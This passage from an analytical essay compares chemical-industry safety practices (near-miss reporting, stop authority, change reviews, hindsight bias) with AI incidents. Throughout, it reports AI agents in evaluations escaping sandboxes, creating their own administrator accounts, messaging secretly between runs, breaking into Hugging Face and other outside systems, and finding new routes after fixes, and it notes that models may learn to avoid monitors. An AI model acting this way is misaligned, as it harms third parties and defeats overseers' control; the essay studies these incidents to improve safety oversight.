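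Robert Hall of the Chemical Safety Board applied the idea to T2, but T2's case only loosely resembles NASA's. NASA's engineers reviewed each problem and recorded why they thought it was acceptable. T2 and Morton had hardly any safety standard to loosen. T2's owners never measured how much heat their reaction could produce, and nobody at Morton investigated the hot batches.

Gradual drift explains the routine bypassing at Bayer better than it explains the fatal startup. Feeding waste into a nearly empty treater was a large departure from the operators' usual practice.

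OpenAI's response was closer to NASA's cycle, because staff twice reviewed a problem and let the evaluations continue. The two decisions were only ten days apart, which left little time for standards to drift, but the drift may have begun with the earlier sandbox escapes that an employee described to *TIME*.

Vaughan's account fits Longview least well, because the minimum wall thickness stayed the same through all three inspections and the company did not act on it. Longview may be closer to a knowing gamble, the explanation Vaughan rejected for NASA, though the managers' reasons are still unknown.

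In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argues that regulators should pay more attention to the social setting in which people make decisions. A fine may deter a manager who weighs a known danger against the cost of repairs, but it is less likely to influence one who sees no danger.

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner compared public inquiries into three disasters. Their common features included rigid beliefs within institutions, "decoy" problems that distracted people from the real danger, and neglected complaints from outsiders. Such problems accumulate during a period that Turner later called the incubation of a disaster. The essay *Disaster Incubation* explains that the idea combines how people think with how organizations work.

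Several of these features appear in the seven cases. Morton's supervisors held a rigid belief that overheating was only a quality problem. The clogged vent that Bayer's operator suspected was a decoy, and so was the flaw in OpenAI's package server, although the flaw was real and needed fixing.

The length of the incubation period depends on where the investigator starts. It lasted nine years at Morton if it began with the research review, and about two months at OpenAI if it began with an agent's first attempt to get online. An investigator could choose an earlier date for either. A theory that fits both periods can suggest what to look for, but it can't predict when an accident will happen. Turner also derived the common features from disasters, so they can't be used to estimate how many organizations have the same problems but never have a disaster.

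### The hindsight objection

The same difficulty affects all seven cases, because investigators start from an accident and work backward.

Suppose ten of 1,000 chemical plants will have an explosion, and eight of those ten have had overheated batches. If only 200 of the other 990 plants have had them, overheating helps predict an explosion, because about 4 percent of plants with overheating explode, compared with 0.25 percent of the rest. But if 792 of the other 990 have had them, the rate is 1 percent in both groups, and overheating doesn't help predict which plants will explode. An investigator who visited only the ten plants with explosions would find eight with overheating in either case.

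Knowing the result can also distort how people judge the evidence. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a short account of an event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group received only the account. The other four groups were each told a different outcome, so three of them had false information.

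Students who did not know the outcome of the war gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory on average. Those told that the British had won put it at 57 percent. In all 24 comparisons across the events, people told of an outcome considered it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also affected which facts students thought mattered. They rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers had become cautious only after suffering setbacks averaged 4.3 among students told no outcome, but 5.8 among those told of a British victory. Likewise, a line on a batch sheet may look much more important to someone who knows that the reactor exploded.

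Asking people to ignore the outcome did little to reduce its effect on their answers. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they had not known what happened, and knowing the outcome still shifted their answers by an average of 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Knowing the outcome shifted those guesses by 8.7 points.

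Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists three. A 2021 replication of the second experiment, with 890 participants, found a moderate effect, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. The bias is probably real, though its size in any particular investigation is uncertain.

Fischhoff called the tendency to see a known outcome as inevitable "creeping determinism." The CSB's digest on Morton may show a trace of it. The digest says that the share of overheated batches rose "significantly" after the move to larger kettles, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

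Better evidence would have to include warning signs that were not followed by an accident. For Morton, these would be batches at similar plants that overheated but did not explode. For Longview, the evidence would cover other tanks that inspectors rated unfit, including how long their owners kept using them and how many failed. For OpenAI, it would cover every comparable alert that the on-call staff handled that spring and summer, and how many turned out to be harmless. None of the investigators published such a comparison. Anthropic came closest by searching 481 million transcripts, but it counted incidents and did not test which earlier signs predicted them.

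A signal can deserve a response even if an accident usually doesn't follow. In the first version of the imaginary example, 200 of the 208 plants with overheated batches never explode. But if a $10,000 test at each of the 208 plants would prevent explosions at the other eight, the testing saves money as long as each explosion would cost more than $260,000.

The objection is weakest when, before the accident, someone described the danger or set a limit that called for action. The Longview warning meets that test. Comparison data would help show how likely the tank was to fail that year, but the national standard required the owner to act even without such data.

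The warnings at Bayer were also recognizable before the accident. Engineers had set the interlock's temperature in advance, and investigators of the 1993 explosion had recommended better control of bypasses. At Morton, the researchers' 1989 request for tests is strong evidence because they made it before production began. About a quarter of all the batches ran hot, too many to dismiss as a few oddities picked out afterward.

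The T2 and OpenAI cases are only partly examples of ignored warnings. After Batch 5, T2's owners had good reason to measure the heat of the reaction, but the batch did not reveal the second reaction with the solvent. OpenAI's responders had reason to pause on June 27 because of the messages between agents, but outsiders can't tell how unusual the June 27 alert looked without a count of similar alerts.

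The hindsight objection is strongest for Louisville's 2012 test. The test concerned a different product, and a designer in 2021 would have had little reason to search for it. But the plant's decision to skip a hazard analysis looks wrong even without hindsight, because its own review had found that one was necessary.

Anthropic's staff received no alert that they could have discounted. The transcripts also stand out more now than they would have among millions of others. The failure to check the network connection is easier to criticize, because Anthropic's instructions to the models depended on the state of that connection.

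## Which chemical safety practices carry over to AI incidents

Chemical companies respond to warnings in several established ways, such as investigating by a deadline, stopping work, or testing the mixture in a laboratory. AI developers have begun to adopt versions of most of these practices. Some suit AI incidents well, but others need changes because agents are less predictable than chemicals and can act faster than most companies investigate.

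### A deadline for investigating near misses

OSHA's rule gives a company 48 hours to start investigating a serious near miss, but starting on time achieves little if nobody finishes the follow-up work. Rasmussen, Drupsteen and Dyreborg (2013), in *Can We Use Near-Miss Reports for Accident Prevention?*, studied the three companies that operated oil and gas platforms in the Danish North Sea. Two of them used software that reminded staff of deadlines for follow-up work, but staff could postpone the deadlines and often did. At a safety meeting at one company, someone asked colleagues not to put a problem on the action list "because then it will never be done."

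OpenAI's closest equivalent is its 30-minute rule, under which staff should pause work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. Together, the two limits allow about an hour between the finding and the pause. Neither covers investigating why an agent misbehaved, which takes longer.

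Forty-eight hours is too long to wait before starting an investigation if the agents keep running. OpenAI received the network alert on June 27, and by early on June 29 agents had begun running their own code on the package server. A chemical company loses little by starting the next day, because an overheated batch has usually cooled down by the time anyone investigates it, but an AI developer needs to pause the agents first.

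### Whether near-miss programs prevent accidents

The most encouraging results come from individual sites. Mckay's *Measures of Effect* describes a petrochemical construction project that introduced a near-miss program during heavy construction. Near-miss reports rose by 966 percent. OSHA-recordable injuries fell significantly, but first-aid cases fell only marginally. Construction work changes from month to month, which could explain part of the decline in injuries.

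Some American railroads let employees report close calls confidentially through NASA. In a presentation for the Federal Railroad Administration, Reilly (2017) credited five years of such reporting with 16 percent fewer derailments across the system and 31 percent fewer at the largest yard. But the yard had about 1.4 fewer derailments a year, a drop small enough that chance could explain it.

A later and broader evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), was less favorable. It found that participating railroads had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently over time, and it could not separate the program's effect from that of other safety measures. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration*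 (2026) examined how one large railroad set up its program, so it does not settle whether the program reduces accidents.

*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in hospitals. It found some changes to procedures, but little evidence that patients came to less harm or that managers dealt with underlying causes. Hospitals had plenty of reports to work from, as staff in England filed 612,414 in the six months to March 2012.

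These weak results could mean that near misses are a poor guide to accidents, or that organizations collect reports and then change little. The rail evaluation partly supports the second explanation. Of 232 corrective actions, only 16 percent were engineering changes. The most common were written notices, visual markers and changes to procedures. Only one railroad had a formal process for tracking its corrective actions, so most could not have known which ones worked.

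Companies also fail to learn from near misses that don't look dangerous. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analyzed American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. Morton's overheated batches also lacked such signs.

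*Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 facilities to divide a near-miss program into seven stages, so that a plant can find its weakest one. Stavropoulou and colleagues suggest defining explicitly what counts as an incident and letting clinical teams, rather than a central department, run the incident-reporting system. An AI developer could do the same by listing events that always count as incidents, such as an agent getting online during a run that was meant to be offline, and having the teams that run evaluations follow them up.

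### Authority to stop, and conditions for restarting

Many chemical companies allow any worker to stop a job that looks unsafe. Nobody can count the explosions this has prevented, so the case for it rests mainly on accidents in which people kept working. Those accidents also show its weaknesses. The Louisville plant had set limits for when staff should evacuate, but key employees did not know them. Bayer had a review before startup, but the team marked unfinished checks as complete.

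An AI evaluation is easier to stop safely than a chemical reaction. If an operator turns off the stirring and cooling halfway through a batch, the reaction may heat up out of control, whereas a paused agent takes no further action. Finding every run that needs to stop can be harder. On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs more than five and a half hours after an alert. It is developing tools to let responders halt evaluations across the company by task, type of agent or type of workload.

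Stopping the agents also doesn't undo what they did. In June they had created their own administrator accounts on the package server, and these would have remained after the runs ended. An AI developer has to check for accounts, credentials and messages that agents left behind, just as a chemical plant inspects its equipment before restarting.

In August, OpenAI handled its largest planned training run much as a careful chemical company would handle a new process. According to its summary, OpenAI kept the run on hold while it trained smaller models and tested their behavior and its own safeguards. But the company did not say what results would be good enough to proceed. Staff should write down the required results before the tests begin, because a team that is behind schedule will be tempted to accept whatever it gets.

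### Reviews before a change of scale or capability

Morton moved to larger kettles without the review its own rules required, and the UK AI Security Institute relied on a risk judgment it had made about weaker models. As with stopping work, the evidence for reviewing such changes comes mostly from accidents that happened when no review was done.

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that assesses what its leading models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. A review tied to a model's release would have missed the research model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The company now says it will test alignment throughout a model's development, including for models it uses only internally.

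The main difficulty is deciding when a change has happened. A new reactor arrives on a particular day, but a model can change during a training run without anyone choosing it, as happened when OpenAI's agents increasingly shared data without permission. Developers therefore need to repeat the review at set intervals and whenever a measured behavior passes a limit. OpenAI plans to set such limits for its training runs, some requiring immediate containment and others requiring fixes that can wait until the next run.

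Engineers can calculate much of how a larger vessel will behave because they know how its volume and wall area will grow. Developers have no such formula for going from ten agents to 1,000. Isolated agents pose 1,000 small risks, but if the agents share a server, one agent's discovery can help all the others.

### Testing for hazards beforehand

Laboratory tests have led companies to change their equipment. The Louisville company, for example, enlarged the relief valves on two reactors. Such tests work because a small sample of a mixture gives off the same heat per gram as a full batch under the same conditions.

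No comparable test predicts what an agent will do. Its behavior can depend on the task, the wording of its instructions, how long it has been working, and whether the setting appears real to it. Testing the sandbox instead of the agent helps, but only against the escape routes the testers try. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but agents still got out through previously unknown flaws.

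A small trial run can also miss behavior as rare as the break-ins that Anthropic found, so a trial without problems shows little about rare cases. Small trials are much better at revealing common behavior, and if agents in one try to get around a block on their task, the developer has good reason not to start a large run.

Developers can test agents under the worst plausible conditions, as chemists do in adiabatic tests. They might give an agent an impossible task, plenty of time, a shared server and no filters, while people watch closely. Since July, OpenAI has built a test that measures how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym, and it is automating simulated attacks on its own sandboxes.

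### Control of contractors

Under OSHA's rule, a plant that hires contractors for certain kinds of work must check their safety records and warn them about the hazards. Contractors can also give valuable warnings, as the Longview inspection showed, but they may have more to lose by doing so. At one of the Danish offshore companies, employees, especially those who worked for contractors, were somewhat anxious about reporting near misses. A firm that tests AI models may likewise hesitate to admit a mistake to a major customer.

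Anthropic's four incidents happened in a contractor's exercises. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) notes that a Meta model also reached another company's systems because of a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before each hacking evaluation that the model has no internet access. This check takes little effort and is directly comparable to a plant checking an interlock before startup.

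The comparison is weaker on supervision. A plant owner's staff can see the equipment a maintenance contractor works on, but an AI model may run on a tester's network, where the developer cannot see the settings. A tester may also work with several developers' models, as the UK institute did, so one bad setting can cause incidents at more than one company. A developer that finds a fault at one tester should therefore warn its other testers at once.

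### Indicators other than visible harm

Under the oil industry's standard, refineries count exceeded limits and overdue repairs as well as explosions. An AI developer could count attempts to leave a sandbox, failed stop commands, severe alerts that nobody answered in time, and transcripts that no person or monitor reviewed. Because the developer would know exactly how many runs it had done, it could calculate rates more easily than a plant can.

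Counts that depend on people's willingness to report are hard to interpret at refineries, and *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) describes the same problem in hospitals. In a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, 1,551 had seen a near miss in the past year, but only 31 percent of those had formally reported one. *Gains getting near misses reported*, first presented at a process safety conference in 2000, estimates that there are about 100 near misses for every accident, yet reports that many companies receive fewer than one near-miss report per accident. The figure of 100 is as doubtful as Heinrich's fixed ratio, but a company with fewer near-miss reports than accidents is clearly missing most of its near misses.

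Automatic monitors don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. However, a better monitor will find more incidents even if the agents haven't changed. Developers can correct for this by running the new monitor on old transcripts, as OpenAI did after the break-in. It is harder to correct for the effects of training models to avoid whatever the monitor flags, since the count may then fall because the models have learned to avoid detection.

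### Protected reporting and the aviation model

The best-known system for protecting people who report mistakes comes from aviation. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later, but United shared the lesson only within the company. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), opened a reporting program the next year. The program received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports, so NASA took over in 1976.

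According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details, and they then remove anything that could identify the person. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. The FAA will not fine reporters or suspend their licenses for an unintentional violation if they file within ten days, have had no violation in the past five years, and were not involved in a crime or an accident.

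By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It is difficult to analyze that many reports thoroughly. An older InvestigateWest article reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20 percent.

The volume of reports is good evidence that people will describe their mistakes to a neutral body that protects them. The evidence that reporting leads to action is weaker, partly because NASA has no power to order a fix. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that available data had shown repeated close encounters there between helicopters and airplanes. Local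 air traffic controllers had also recommended changes, but the FAA did not analyze the data sufficiently or act in time.

Staff at AI developers have no equivalent of NASA to report to, and California's protections cover only a narrow range of employees and dangers. The aviation model would also need changes, because it addresses pilots' fear of losing their licenses, which the government can promise not to take away. AI researchers are more likely to fear losing their jobs, so their employers would have to promise not to fire them. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes a closer precedent, in which airlines run their own reporting programs and the FAA gives pilots limited immunity.

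Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Multer and colleagues found that smaller railroads had trouble keeping the identities of people who filed reports confidential. At OpenAI, a single team saw agents online in late May, so managers could probably have guessed the source of an unsigned report.

### Independent investigation kept apart from liability

Wei and Heim found that incident reporting systems are rarely designed for both learning and punishment, because the threat of a fine discourages people from reporting. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. Congress did something similar for accident investigations when it barred the use of the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

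An independent investigator can also criticize a regulator. The NTSB addressed 33 of its 50 recommendations on the Washington collision to the FAA. But it cannot enforce them, and its chairwoman was still pressing for action six months later (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

OpenAI first investigated itself. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that the company was working with external advisers and that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the work. METR and Redwood Research later investigated independently, but they lacked the Chemical Safety Board's legal powers and its protection in lawsuits. They also relied on one of the models under investigation, which created a conflict of interest that investigators of a burst reactor don't face.

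### Three practices applied to OpenAI's timeline

Suppose that, from May 2026, OpenAI had used three of these practices: a 48-hour deadline for starting an investigation, a duty to stop with written conditions for restarting, and a review before any significant change.

| Date and event | Investigation deadline | Stopping and restarting | Change review |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26: a team sees agents online | Start by about May 28 | Pause the training run | None |
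| June 27: responders find agents exchanging messages | Start by June 29 | Pause the evaluation | None |
| July 5: responders find the server takeover | Start by July 7 | Stay stopped until the written conditions are met | Review the rebuilt server |
| July 7: evaluations resume | None | Refuse the restart while the messages are unexplained | Review the model and number of agents; begin with a few |
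| July 19: alert at 12:03 UTC | Start by July 21 | Pause by about 12:33, if paged at once | None |

The deadline would have been most useful in May, when OpenAI had more than six weeks to discover the message board and tell other teams about it. In July it would not have been enough by itself, because OpenAI could have met the deadline by opening an investigation on July 7 and still restarted the evaluations the same day.

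A pause on June 27 would probably have led responders to discover that the server had been taken over the day before. It would also have ended the agents' use of the server a week sooner. Whether it would have prevented the July attack depends on what OpenAI required before restarting. If responders had only repaired the server, agents could still have found the other flaw.

Conditions for restarting would therefore probably have made the most difference. Before restarting, OpenAI could have required staff to explain why agents in separate runs were communicating, consult everyone who had seen similar behavior, and show in a small trial that it had stopped. OpenAI would not have met the first condition on July 7, because the leaders of the response did not know about the message board.

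The change review would have covered the rebuilt server, but it should also have covered the model. A reviewer who knew how OpenAI had trained the research model would have had a strong reason to start with a few closely watched agents. Agents were back online early on July 8 and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11, so staff watching a small trial would have had about three days to notice a problem.

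The same rules would also have stopped some harmless work. We can't tell how much without a count of similar alerts, but a pause of a few hours is much less disruptive than the months of delay that followed the break-in.

### Agents that find another way out

Agents can find ways around a fix, a problem that a chemical plant doesn't face when it repairs a relief valve. By June 17 they were exchanging messages through a second package server, and in July they found a new way online after OpenAI closed the old one.

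Risk is commonly estimated by multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards, but this can understate the danger when agents make many attempts. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three will fail together once in a million times, which may be safe enough for a process that relies on them once a year. But if 1,200 agents each make 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one escape is 70 percent. The actual chance is lower if the agents keep repeating the same failed attempt, and higher if they learn from one another.

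Repairs therefore have to address why agents try, as well as the routes they use. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Chemical engineers similarly prefer to design out a hazard before adding controls. Rewarding better behavior is less dependable than replacing a dangerous solvent, because a developer can only observe that the model misbehaves less often and can't confirm that the hazard is gone.

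### Too much to read, and some of it dangerous to publish

A chemical plant may produce a few batch sheets a day, whereas the first filter in Anthropic's search left 9.2 million transcripts that needed a closer look. NASA receives about 408 aviation reports per working day. At that rate, its analysts would need about 90 years to screen the 9.2 million transcripts.

Developers have to use AI for most of this work, even though an AI reviewer can accept another model's false explanation for its actions. They can reduce this problem by first checking records that need little interpretation. For example, a network log can show that a run meant to be offline reached an outside address, whatever reasons the agent gave. People can then read the transcripts connected to such events, since there are far fewer of them.

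Sharing results is usually riskier for AI incidents than for chemical accidents. A report on how sugar syrup decomposes helps plant engineers far more than it helps anyone planning an attack, but a detailed account of how agents escaped might let attackers repeat the escape. Cybersecurity researchers partly solve this problem by telling the software's maker about a flaw and normally waiting for a repair before publishing details. Developers can report management failures without that delay. OpenAI could have told other developers in July that an on-call team had let an evaluation continue, without describing any software flaw.

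### Incidents that investigators can repeat

AI investigators have a large advantage over chemical accident investigators because they can re-run an incident. After the explosion at T2, the Chemical Safety Board had to reconstruct the reaction from small samples, whereas Anthropic re-ran its own incidents and found that its first explanation was wrong.

Developers can also test a proposed safeguard on records of the incident. OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its public products on transcripts from the July attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Chemical engineers can calculate whether a larger vent would have saved a reactor, but they can't repeat the accident to check.

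Stored transcripts could also help with the hindsight problem. A developer could search all its past runs for the signals that preceded an incident, count how often nothing serious followed, and work out which signals justify a pause. Chemical investigators have no comparable record of batches that overheated harmlessly at other plants.

These advantages depend on keeping complete records where agents cannot alter them and on keeping the model available. OpenAI did not keep the model available for METR and Redwood.

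### Chemical plants, aviation or cybersecurity

Mogull, chief analyst at the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, argues that the escapes resemble industrial accidents more than ordinary computer failures. Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests, whereas customers who lose service in a cloud outage chose their provider. Mogull compares Hugging Face to a town downwind of a chemical plant, and expects governments to regulate AI developers if they cannot show they have control.

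OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so Mogull goes too far in saying that the victims had no relationship with the companies responsible. But supplying a company does not mean consenting to an attack by it, so the argument about consent holds. Axios reported that the agents also entered the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, as well as an account at another service. The industrial comparison is a good reason to protect outsiders by law. It is less useful for working out how to contain an agent, and most of Mogull's practical advice, such as assuming that the agent is hostile and monitoring it independently of its own logs, comes from cybersecurity.

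Wei and Heim think aviation's methods could be useful for AI. They note that the FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programs for people in different jobs, and that many different people may likewise see AI incidents. One study they cite estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. But an AI agent's misbehavior may be harder to recognize than a wildlife collision, and more embarrassing to report. Airlines can also use each other's lessons because they fly many of the same aircraft. AI developers use different models, but they may share testing firms, package servers and evaluations, and could start by exchanging warnings about those.

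IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a cybersecurity view. Of the three fields, cybersecurity has the most experience with opponents who adapt, and its methods for isolating networks, replacing stolen credentials and disclosing flaws apply almost directly. But OpenAI's staff used these methods on July 5 and 6, and the agents were online again within two days of the repair. Unlike a company defending itself against outside hackers, OpenAI could change what the agents were trying to do and how many there were, because it had chosen the tasks, trained the model and decided how many agents to run.
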